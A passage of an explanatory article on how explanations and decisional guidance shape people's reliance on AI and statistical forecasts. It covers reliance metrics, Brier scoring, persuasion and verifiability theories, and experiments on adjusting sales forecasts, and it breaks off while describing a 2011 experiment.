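# How explanations and decisional guidance affect people's use of AI forecasts

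## What explanations and guidance are, and how their effects are measured

Algorithmic advice is a forecast, risk score or recommendation from a statistical model or AI system that a person may follow, adjust or reject. Companies use it to plan their stock, hospitals use it to estimate risk, and language models (AI systems that write text) now estimate the probability of world events and of advances in AI itself. Designers often add explanations or decisional guidance to this advice. An explanation describes how or why the system produced the advice. Decisional guidance helps the user decide what to do with it, especially when to accept it and when to depart from it. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could already explain its conclusions. Designers hope these features help people judge forecasts better, and researchers have tested whether they do, using forecasts of sales, share prices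 and political events.

Suppose a policy analyst opens a page with a question at the top: will any AI model score at least 90% on a certain programming test by a date twelve months away? Beneath the question stands an AI system's forecast, 10%. A written rationale follows. The best score so far is 54%, it has risen by about two points a month, and at that pace it will reach 78% by the deadline. Three links lead to the sources of these figures, and at the bottom a box invites the analyst to enter a different probability. The example is invented, but its layout is close to the form that Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, gave to business students: a chart of a share price, a forecast, a few lines of explanation, and the question whether the reader would like to modify the forecast. (A DSS is a decision support system,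 software that helps people make decisions and leaves the final choice to them.)

The 10% is a probability forecast, which gives the chance that a stated event will happen. A point forecast gives a single number, here a best score of 78 on the closing date. An interval forecast gives a range and the chance that the outcome will fall inside it. All three forms can express the same information. If the errors follow a bell curve, a point forecast of 78 with a 95% interval from 60 to 96 implies a chance of about 10% that the score reaches 90. Once the outcome is known, a user can measure how far the point forecast missed and check whether the interval contained the outcome, but a single forecast of 10% is compatible with the event happening or not.

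### Kinds of explanation

Explanations are usually classified by content, by how users get to them, and by format. This classification grew out of research on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules and facts taken from specialists. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, discussed the theory behind these systems' explanations, and Gönül and colleagues summarise the classification.

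The most important feature of an explanation is its content. A trace explanation shows how the system reached its output by giving the steps or inputs it used. The analyst's screen shows a trace if the system actually took the best score, added two points for each month and compared the result with 90. A justification explanation shows why the output should be believed by giving reasons or causes. One example is that recent training methods help mainly with short programming tasks, while the test consists mostly of long ones. A strategic explanation describes the system's general plan for a type of problem, such as always looking for a trend first and then correcting it for announced product releases. Traces are the easiest to produce, because a rule-based program generates them as a by-product, and they were the most common type when Gönül and colleagues wrote. Designers seldom offered strategic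 explanations, which are hard to generate. In the expert-system research, justifications were the most successful type at getting users to accept a conclusion.

That record doesn't show whether the reasons in a justification played any part in producing the output. In the students' booklets, one explanation attributed a rise in the share price to a new government subsidy. But the price series were artificial, and the forecasts came from Holt's exponential smoothing, a formula that projects a series forward from its recent level and trend, so no subsidy entered the calculation. This gap is harder to spot with language models, because they can write what looks like a trace whether or not the steps in it produced the forecast. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that users are often unaware that a model's explanations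 can be inconsistent or unfaithful to what the model did. An explanation can also be wrong when the forecast is correct, or look sound when the forecast is wrong.

Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets the user establish, with acceptable effort, whether the advice is correct. The analyst can open the table of test results, confirm the 54% and redo the sum in a few minutes. She cannot confirm in the same way that the trend will hold for another year. Most explanations of forecasts are only partly verifiable in this sense, because users can inspect the inputs but inferring the future from them takes judgement.

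Explanations can reach users in three ways. Automatic explanations are always on view, like the rationale on the analyst's screen. User-invoked explanations sit behind a link or a key. What the literature calls "intelligent" explanations appear when a rule in the program detects signs that the user needs one, for example because she has typed a number far from 10%. The choice affects research as well as design. Gönül and colleagues cite the view that people ask for an explanation as long as they expect its benefit to exceed the mental effort. People who click the link therefore differ from those who don't, and comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the explanation with the readers' motives for opening it.

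Format is the simplest dimension. The 2006 scheme separates text explanations from multimedia ones, which use charts and animation. The text is either fixed in advance or assembled from stock sentences by rule. Multimedia explanations cost more to build and may be more persuasive. Language models can now write fluent new text for every forecast at almost no cost, an option the scheme did not include.

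### Guidance and restrictiveness

An explanation is about the forecast, while guidance is about what the user does next. Silver (1991) made guidance a research topic in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*. He started from the premise that people using a decision support system have to make many small judgements, such as what to do next or how to evaluate a figure, and that the system may steer those judgements whether or not its designer meant it to. In a later chapter, *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems*, Silver (2008) defined decisional guidance as the way a system "enlightens, sways, or directs" its users as they choose and use its functions. He discussed it alongside system restrictiveness, the way a system limits which procedures users can follow.

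In *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, Parkes (2010) uses Silver's distinction between informative guidance, which supplies relevant material such as the definition of a term, and suggestive guidance, which recommends how to proceed. In *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2021) add an intermediate type from Silver's later work, quasi-suggestive guidance, which makes no recommendation but lets the user infer one directly. On the analyst's screen, the three types could look as follows.

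| Feature | Possible form on the screen |
|---|---|
| Informative guidance | A note that 6 of the system's last 50 forecasts near 10% came true |
| Quasi-suggestive guidance | A note that most users who raised such forecasts ended further from the outcome |
| Suggestive guidance | Advice to keep the 10% unless the analyst knows of something the three sources leave out |
| Restrictiveness | A block on any change of less than five percentage points |

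In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) built a sales-forecasting program that refused adjustments below a set size and told users that it allowed adjustments only for major factors the statistical forecast had missed. Designers can also restrict users by leaving out a tool, limiting the range of a setting, or fixing the order of work, for instance by requiring a reason for one adjustment before users move to the next product. Guidance may be the same for everyone in the same situation or adapted to the individual, and it may appear automatically or only on request. Goodwin and colleagues observe, following Silver, that the less a system restricts its users, the more room there is for guidance and the more users may need it.

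Inadvertent guidance is easy to overlook. If the analyst's box already contains the figure 10, she can agree by doing nothing, whereas if it is empty she has to enter a figure. The order of the three links will influence which one she opens. Parkes quotes Silver's argument that a designer who chooses not to provide deliberate guidance accepts the effects of inadvertent guidance. An experiment's "no guidance" condition therefore always contains some inadvertent guidance.

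The border between guidance and explanation is also blurry. Parkes lists explanation facilities among the examples of guidance, and Schemmer and colleagues propose systems that withhold the recommendation and show only the explanation, in the hope that users will stay engaged and keep their skills. But an explanation without a recommendation can easily become quasi-suggestive guidance. If the opening screen omitted the 10% and kept the rationale, a trend that reaches 78 when the threshold is 90 would still point to "no".

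### How far people follow advice

Most measures of advice-taking assume that a person, whom psychologists call the judge, records a first estimate, then receives advice, then gives a final estimate. The opening screen does not allow this order, because the analyst sees the 10% before she commits to a number. Experimenters usually ask for a number first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this sequence, while four (some of them in papers with several experiments) showed the advice from the start.

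Let the analyst write down 40%, then see the AI's 10% with its rationale, and settle on 25%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

= (25 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the estimate can produce an extreme weight. For example, a user who starts at 11%, sees advice of 10% and ends at 13% gets a weight of −2. Researchers have to decide how to handle such values, and their decision can affect the average.

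Where there is no first estimate, researchers count departures from the advice. Gönül and colleagues used two such measures:

adjustment rate = forecasts that users changed / forecasts that users received

adjustment size = |adjusted forecast − forecast provided| / forecast provided × 100

The second formula suits share prices but is misleading for small probabilities. The analyst moved from the AI's 10% to 25%, a change of only 15 percentage points, but the formula would count this as a 150% adjustment.

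For decisions between fixed options, such as yes and no, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two further ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice, including those where the user would have chosen the same option anyway. The switch fraction covers only decisions on which the user and the system initially disagreed, and is the share of these that the user changed to match the advice.

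### Whether people follow the right advice

None of the ratios so far takes account of whether the advice was any good. Reliance means following the advice; over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Discernment is the share of correct advice that a user follows minus the share of incorrect advice that they follow. It also equals 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the rate of rejecting correct advice and the rate of following incorrect advice. A user who accepts all advice or rejects all advice has a discernment of zero.

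A hypothetical example shows why discernment, the rate of following right advice minus the rate of following wrong advice, matters more than either rate alone. A user receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, she follows 56 of the 70 right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so her discernment is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With long and confident explanations, she follows 63 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rises from 68 to 84 and her under-reliance halves, but her discernment falls to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. This is an example of persuasive overload, in which users get more explanation, or more convincing explanation, than they can check, and their acceptance rises but their discernment does not. A study that measured only acceptance or only under-reliance would count these explanations as a success. The number of correct decisions she makes also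 depends on how often the advice is right.

These rates can overstate the system's influence, because they count a wrong answer as over-reliance even if the user already had it in mind before she saw the same wrong advice. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore looked only at cases where the user and the system initially disagreed and one of them was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes.

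| First answer | Advice | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes her answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes her answer | Over-reliance |

Two ratios follow from the table:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

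relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

The newer ratios isolate the effect of the advice better, but when the user and the system make the same error, neither ratio captures whether an explanation strengthens her belief in it. Researchers have not agreed on a measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older rates, ten used the newer ratios, and two classified the technology's influence on the decision as beneficial or harmful. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople, often for tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not apply well to an analyst who knows her subject.

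All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations. The analyst might question a language model for half an hour, accept its account of the trend, reject its probability, and adopt its framing of the problem without noticing. There is then no single point that separates her first estimate from the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking influence from turn to turn and recording what users do to check an answer, such as which sources they open. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual rates look good.

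### Scoring a probability

Over-reliance, under-reliance and discernment are harder to measure for forecasts than for quiz questions, because measuring them requires knowing whether the advice was right. A single outcome cannot show whether a 10% forecast was right, since events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. If an experimenter labels the advice by the outcome, a user who sensibly follows perfect 10% forecasts will be recorded as over-relying in a tenth of cases.

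Forecasting researchers avoid the verdict and score the distance between probability and outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the analyst's single question the scores are these.

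| Estimate | Score if the event does not occur | Score if the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Her first estimate, 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The AI's forecast, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Her final estimate, 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

Her weight of advice is 0.5 whatever the outcome. If no model reaches 90% on the test, moving towards the advice lowers her score from 0.16 to 0.0625. If one does, it raises her score from 0.36 to 0.5625.

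On a single question, a compromise between two estimates always scores between them. Over several questions, it can score better than both, which researchers call complementary performance. Suppose we add a second question on which the analyst starts at 10% and the AI gives 40%, and neither event occurs. The analyst and the AI each average 0.085 alone, while the midpoint of 25% on both questions averages 0.0625. The compromise does better because the analyst and the AI make their larger errors on different questions. An explanation that persuaded the analyst to adopt the AI's figure on both questions would eliminate this gain, since her average would then be the AI's 0.085.

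Users' own reports, like acceptance, are not a reliable measure of better judgement. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so people may rely on a system they do not much trust because it saves time, or trust a system merely because it agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected self-reports, most often of users' confidence in their decisions, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that these do not necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate. Users can even be more satisfied with a design that helps them less. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), online participants adjusted forecasts of Walmart's sales using three designs of forecasting software. Showing them the components of each forecast, such as the trend and the weekly cycle, reduced harmful adjustments, but participants reported the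 greatest satisfaction with the design that hid the components.

The analyst's one outcome also can't show whether she was right to move from 40% to 25%. The move improves her expected Brier score if the event's true chance was below 32.5%, the midpoint of her two estimates, and worsens it if the chance was higher. Even if the chance was exactly 25%, which would make her final estimate perfect, the move worsens her score one time in four. The average gain in that case is 0.0225 per forecast, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so an experimenter would need about 130 independent questions like this one for the gain to be two standard errors above zero. Questions about AI progress are seldom independent, because one strong new model can resolve a dozen of them on the same day. A hundred such forecasts may therefore carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent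 ones.

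## Why an explanation might help or mislead

Until the closing date, the analyst can judge the 10% forecast only by what comes with it. Some researchers expect an explanation to teach her about the problem or help her catch errors, while others expect it mainly to make her agree with the forecast.

### Learning

For about two decades after MYCIN, designers assumed that expert systems needed explanations but had no theory of what users gained from them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, based one on the psychology of learning. They distinguished feedforward explanations, which prepare the user for the task before she sees the system's conclusion, from feedback explanations, which account for the conclusion after she has seen it. As Gönül and colleagues summarise the theory, people who use explanations learn from them, so they make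 faster and more accurate decisions and come to see the system as easier to use, more useful and more trustworthy. Together these effects lead them to accept the system.

If the theory is right, the gain should build up slowly and continue after the explanations stop. After reading fifty rationales, the analyst might notice that test scores tend to stall above 80%, and use this on the next question even if it came without a rationale. An experiment that lasts an hour could miss such a gain.

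*An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993) had already reported a first test, in which eighty novices and experts made financial judgements with the help of an expert system. The more feedback explanations participants used, the more accurate their judgements were, but they did not find the system any more useful. People who used more feedforward explanations found the system more useful but were no more accurate. The theory derives both effects from learning, yet they did not occur together for either type of explanation. Participants also used the fewest explanations when they strongly agreed or disagreed with the system, although strong disagreement is where somebody is most likely to be badly wrong. The gain in accuracy may partly reflect differences between the people who chose to read more explanations and those who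 chose to read fewer.

Analysts also need to see outcomes to learn to forecast. A feedback explanation arrives seconds after the forecast, but the outcome may not be known for a year. In the meantime, the analyst can learn to forecast as the system does and repeat its mistakes.

### Persuasion

A reader can also accept a conclusion without learning anything. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposes that people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, they think carefully about the arguments and relate them to what they already know, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues, such as the expertise of the source or the number of arguments. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and their ability, such as whether they know the subject,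 can follow the message and are free from distraction. When either is low, they rely more on cues and less on the quality of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a multiple-choice exam, in which a student who hasn't studied uses rules such as "a" being seldom correct instead of weighing each answer.

The same feature can work on both routes. For example, a careful reader can assess each of nine arguments, while a hurried reader may simply take the number as a sign of strength. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a rule that "length implies strength", which people may learn if the strong messages they meet are usually also long. It cites an experiment in which people who seemed to be using such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. The rule made some sense when each extra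 argument took effort to write. But a language model can produce nine arguments as easily as three, and its prose can be just as fluent when the forecast is bad.

Applied to forecasts, the theory predicts persuasive overload, in which long, fluent and confident explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, especially if they are short of time or knowledge. This prediction is uncertain even if the theory is right, because these cues can backfire. Gönül and colleagues point out that a long explanation may bore people into reading only part of it, and that a very confident one may look unrealistic, since nobody can be certain about the future.

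Careful reading doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, in which a person's existing attitude biases her thoughts, so an analyst who expects fast progress may find it easier to think of objections to 10% than reasons for it. Their theory is also about attitudes, meaning people's general evaluations of things, which they think can't be correct in any absolute sense. It therefore covers how far people change their minds and how long the change lasts, but not whether the new opinion is more accurate than the old one.

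### The cost of checking

People often accept advice that they could have checked. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that users rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes over-reliance as a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. Users can do the task alone, check the advice or just accept it, and they choose by weighing the benefits of each option against the time and effort it takes. For example, few people use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a mistake would do them too much harm.

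A simplified version of this choice is that checking pays when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose advice is wrong 30% of the time, a check catches half of the errors, and an error costs $40. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.3 × 0.5 × $40 = $6, so a check that takes $4 worth of time is worthwhile. If the advice is wrong only 10% of the time, the benefit drops to $2 and the same check is no longer worthwhile. A sensible user of a very good system will therefore let most of its few errors through, so a high rate of over-reliance doesn't prove that people are being careless.

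Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. The reduction should be larger when the task is hard and when the explanation is easy to understand. Higher rewards for a correct answer should also reduce over-reliance. These predictions would explain why explanations had no benefit in many earlier experiments. Reading an AI's written argument about a passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. Their experiments, in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI, supported the predictions.

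But difficulty can also make the explanation harder to check. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations of which features drove a prediction reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. To tell whether a system has weighed the right features of a hard case, a user needs much of the knowledge required to decide the case herself, whereas anyone can check a highlighted path through a maze, even a large one, by tracing it.

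Evidence also suggests that making users do some of the work can help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, on finding shortest paths and correcting text, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. An explanation that takes less effort to use doesn't help if users don't engage with it, and a gap in the explanation may prompt them to start checking.

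### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the advice. Its main example is also a maze. Finding a path may take a long search, but once the AI has drawn one, the user only has to follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. By accepting the paths that cross no walls and solving the other mazes herself, she can do better than she or the AI would alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding a solution, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

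Most explanations are not like this. In another of their examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. The phrases do appear in the review and are good reasons for the label, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights show how the system reached its answer, but not whether the answer is right. A user who spots a bad reason may also reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

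Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations in five tasks allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, including one on predicting share prices, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published.

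Their theory also makes the difference between traces and justifications less important for a single decision, because an explanation only needs to let the user confirm the answer. It can do this even if it misdescribes how the system reached that answer. An accurate list of a model's numerical weights is useless for this purpose if nobody can work through it.

The theories differ most clearly about what happens when an explanation gets longer. Suppose a designer replaces the analyst's short rationale with four pages.

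| Theory | Expected effect of the four pages |
|---|---|
| Learning | Little change on this question, and better judgement on later ones if the pages teach her when trends fail |
| Persuasion | More acceptance whether the forecast is good or bad, especially if she is busy or new to the subject |
| Cost of checking | Less checking, because it now takes longer, unless the pages include a shortcut |
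| Verifiability | No better discernment unless the new material lets her establish whether the forecast is right |

### From reliance to accuracy

How much these effects matter depends on how often the advice is right. Take a task with two options. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *r*₁ the rate at which the user follows right advice, and *r*₀ the rate at which she follows wrong advice. She can reach the correct answer by following right advice, which happens in a share *p* · *r*₁ of cases. She can also reach it by rejecting wrong advice, because with two options the one that remains must be correct. This happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀) of cases. Adding the two gives

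accuracy = *p* · *r*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)

The figures below are hypothetical and assume that 70% of the advice is right.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 + 0.12 = 68% |
| Persuasive | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.595 + 0.075 = 67% |
| Checkable | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.595 + 0.18 = 77.5% |

The user follows right advice equally often with either explanation, so the whole difference of 10.5 points comes from cases where the advice is wrong. A user who accepted all the advice would be right 70% of the time, the same as the system alone, so only the checkable explanation makes her more accurate than the system.

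Now suppose an explanation raises both rates by the same amount *d*. Accuracy changes by *p* · *d* − (1 − *p*) · *d*, or

change in accuracy = *d*(2*p* − 1)

When *p* = 0.7, raising the rates of following right and wrong advice by ten percentage points each adds four points of accuracy. The same rise has no effect on accuracy when *p* = 0.5 and lowers it by two points when *p* = 0.4. An equal rise in both rates therefore improves accuracy whenever advice is right more than half the time. The persuasive explanation in the table lowers accuracy only because it raises the rate for wrong advice by three times as much as the rate for right advice. At *p* = 0.7, accuracy falls if that ratio exceeds 7 to 3. If 90% of the advice were right, the same explanation would raise the user's accuracy from 76% to 79%, even though her discernment would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

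An improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that people understood an explanation. Fok and Weld discuss experiments in which explanations made people more accurate, but they note that the AI was much more accurate than the people, and that no person working with the AI did better than the AI alone. People may have improved only because the explanations led them to agree with the AI more often. A user whose accuracy rises to 79% with advice that is right 90% of the time would still do better by accepting all of it.

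### What a reader can check in a forecast

A user can find the exit of a maze today but can't yet check a forecast against the outcome. Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification is of limited help where chance or hidden factors influence the outcome. A reader can still check some parts of a forecast, as a second example shows.

Suppose an AI system is asked whether, within eight months, any AI model will complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability. It gives a 65% chance. According to its rationale, the best model now manages 3.1-hour tasks at that reliability, and this length has been doubling every four months, so models should reach eight hours in about five and a half months, which leaves some room for delay. These figures are hypothetical, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes measurements of this kind.

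The arithmetic is the easiest part to check:

doublings needed = log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.37

time at a four-month doubling time = 1.37 × 4 ≈ 5.5 months

time at a seven-month doubling time = 1.37 × 7 ≈ 9.6 months

The reader can confirm the calculation with a calculator, but that doesn't show that the inputs are right. She can also look up the 3.1 hours to see whether the source gives that figure and whether anyone has published a newer one. It is harder to check whether the measurement is sound. If the test tasks are easier than real work and the true length is two hours, models need two doublings, which take eight months at the faster pace and fourteen at the slower one.

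The doubling time depends on which models the analyst compares. An analyst who looks only at recent models might find four months, while one who includes older models might find seven, and both could be describing their data correctly. This choice determines the forecast, because models will meet the deadline only if the length doubles about every 5.8 months or faster. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem in which an AI must say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Drawing the path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, and they conjecture that the explanation would help only if it drew the paths to all three. A rationale that gave the forecast for both doubling times would at least let the reader see how much the choice changes it.

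She can also compare the forecast with others from the same system. The chance of reaching eight hours within eight months can't be higher than the chance of reaching it within twelve. If the system gives 65% for the first and 60% for the second, at least one figure is wrong, though she can't tell which. Passing this test proves little, since forecasts can be consistent with each other and still all be much too high.

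A track record is better evidence, but it takes time to accumulate. Suppose the system has made 40 independent forecasts of about 65% with known outcomes. If its probabilities were exactly right, 26 of the events would happen on average, but anything from 20 to 32 would be unsurprising. Forty forecasts are enough to identify a system whose 65% forecasts come true a third of the time, but not to reliably distinguish accurate forecasts from ones that are ten points too high. The record also covers only past questions, which may have been easier than the current one.

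The remaining step is the final judgement, from "five and a half months" to "65%". If the measurement is correct, and the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the length will double fast enough, her forecast should be about 60%. She can't determine that chance from the rationale. Gregor and Benbasat drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a warrant is the principle that connects data to the claim they support. Here the data are the past measurements, and the warrant is that the trend will continue, which the reader can't check yet.

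An explanation that can be only partly checked may even mislead a reader. Once she has opened the source and redone the sum, she has confirmed most of the sentences in the rationale, and may trust the rest for that reason. On Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the accurate details would then be a peripheral cue for the most important claim, which she hasn't checked.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

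If users can't verify a forecast in advance, it seems unfair to judge their reliance by how the forecast turned out. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under what they call outcome-graded reliance, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a user should follow the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and reject its advice otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has acted appropriately, even when the system is wrong.

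People can also rely on an AI well and still get poor results. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that always let people tell whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both follow the advice exactly when it is right, so they score the same on the outcome-graded measure. With so many classes, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

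Grading a user's strategy suits probability forecasts better, but the grade depends on what she knows. If she knows only how well she and the AI have performed in the past, her best policy is always to defer to whichever has the better record, so she can't outperform the better of the two. To do so, she has to recognise the cases where the AI tends to fail. Fok and Weld mention photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it goes wrong. A user might also know that a system rarely raises false alarms, and so accept its alarms and look closely only when it raises none. Either policy can fail if she misjudges her own accuracy. Researchers who want to grade her strategy also have to estimate how accurate she and the AI are on questions of this kind, which requires many outcomes.

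### Explanations with other purposes

One objection to the emphasis on verification is that people want explanations for reasons besides getting the next decision right. Fok and Weld accept this, and limit their claim to decisions that a person makes with AI advice. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, such as a lung-cancer classifier that bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Auditors use them to check whether a company follows the law, and the European Union's data protection law has a provision that people call a "right to explanation". When a model is much better than the experts, the experts may also learn something from its explanations that they can use on later cases, which is close to what Dhaliwal and Benbasat had in mind. A measure of discernment would not capture any of these benefits.

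The objection is strongest for people who are affected by a forecast but don't make the decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because its model predicts that she will default. Neither she nor the bank can verify the prediction, and if she never gets the loan, nobody will ever find out whether it was right. But if the bank tells her that the model used an income of $20,000 and she earns $40,000, she can have the figure corrected and ask for a new decision.

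Accountability can also lead people to want explanations that don't improve accuracy. Gönül and colleagues note that decision makers take advice partly to share responsibility if things go wrong. A manager may value a convincing rationale because she can show it to her superiors later, whether or not she checked it.

These purposes also require different qualities in an explanation. Fok and Weld regard faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning as less important than verifiability when someone is making a single decision. Faithfulness is essential for an audit or an appeal, because a person can only challenge the real grounds of a decision if she knows them. If the bank's system gives a plausible reason that the model never used, the applicant may spend months disproving it and then be refused again.

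## Experiments with guidance on when and how to use advice

Even a good explanation leaves the analyst to decide whether to keep the 10% or change it. Designers can help with that decision more directly by telling her when changes tend to improve the forecast, making her pause before she answers, or blocking some changes. Parkes, who studied 122 people using a decision support system for an insolvency task, points out that design matters both when the user works with the system to produce a recommendation and when she decides whether to act on it. The older experiments on guidance dealt mainly with producing a good answer, while research on sales forecasts and AI advice has dealt more with whether to accept one.

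### Recommending a step or supplying facts

*On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* (Montazemi, Wang and colleagues, 1996) compared suggestive guidance (a recommendation) with informative guidance (only facts). The 282 participants worked on formulating a problem, which means deciding what it consists of before trying to solve it. On a fairly simple task, participants with suggestive guidance did significantly better than those with informative guidance. On a more complex task, participants with informative guidance did better than both those with suggestive guidance and those with only pencil and paper, and the last two groups did not differ significantly.

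This may be because a designer can foresee the right step in a simple task but not in a complex one, where facts remain useful even if the recommended step is wrong. However, the two experiments used different tasks, which may have differed in more than complexity.

Parikh, Fazlollahi and Verma (2001), in *The Effectiveness of Decisional Guidance*, measured several effects of guidance on people who, according to Goodwin and colleagues, were selecting a forecasting model. Every form of guidance improved people's decisions. Suggestive guidance improved them most, satisfied users most and shortened the time they took, but informative guidance taught them more about the problem. (Goodwin and colleagues' literature review credits this experiment to Montazemi and colleagues, but the description fits the one by Parikh and colleagues, whom they credit with the learning result later in the same paper.)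 A recommendation may therefore be more helpful to someone who makes one forecast, while an analyst who will forecast for years might do better with the facts, if what she learns carries over to later questions.

Morana, Schacht and colleagues (2017), in *A review of the nature and effects of guidance design features*, concluded that guidance researchers had no common way of describing what they studied, which made findings from different fields difficult to compare. Morana and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to fix this. Even with a shared vocabulary, measuring task performance and decision quality would not show whether users can tell good guidance from bad.

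### Adjusting sales forecasts

Sales forecasting offers a clearer test because people should follow the system only some of the time. A statistical formula projects sales from past patterns. If a supermarket has announced a promotion that the formula doesn't account for, the forecaster should raise the figure. Without such information, she should usually leave it alone. People tend to change too many forecasts, often because they see patterns in random movements.

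Goodwin (2000) tested three small changes in procedure. In the first, the statistical forecast was the default, and people had to ask explicitly to adjust it. In the second, they had to record a reason for each adjustment. In the third, they gave the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two changes led people to use the statistical forecasts better and made their final forecasts more accurate. The third was less successful.

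None of these procedures gives users information about the particular forecast, yet they seem to have helped people judge when to adjust a forecast, not just made them accept forecasts more often. Goodwin and colleagues reported that requiring reasons significantly reduced unnecessary adjustments without making people less likely to make useful ones. This is probably because writing down a reason takes little effort for someone who knows about a promotion, for example, but more for someone who only feels that the figure looks low and has to invent one.

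Goodwin and colleagues then compared stronger measures in a 2011 experiment, whose results support two different verdicts on guidance. In the experiment, 130 business students in Sydney played forecasters at a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets. Each student forecast one product's sales for 41 successive months, using a graph, a statistical forecast and a message board. In nine of those months, the board showed an upcoming promotion and the estimated effects of similar ones. In another seven, it showed rumours or colleagues' hunches, which sometimes contradicted each other and were right only 62.5% of the time when they agreed on a direction. The other 25 months were ordinary.

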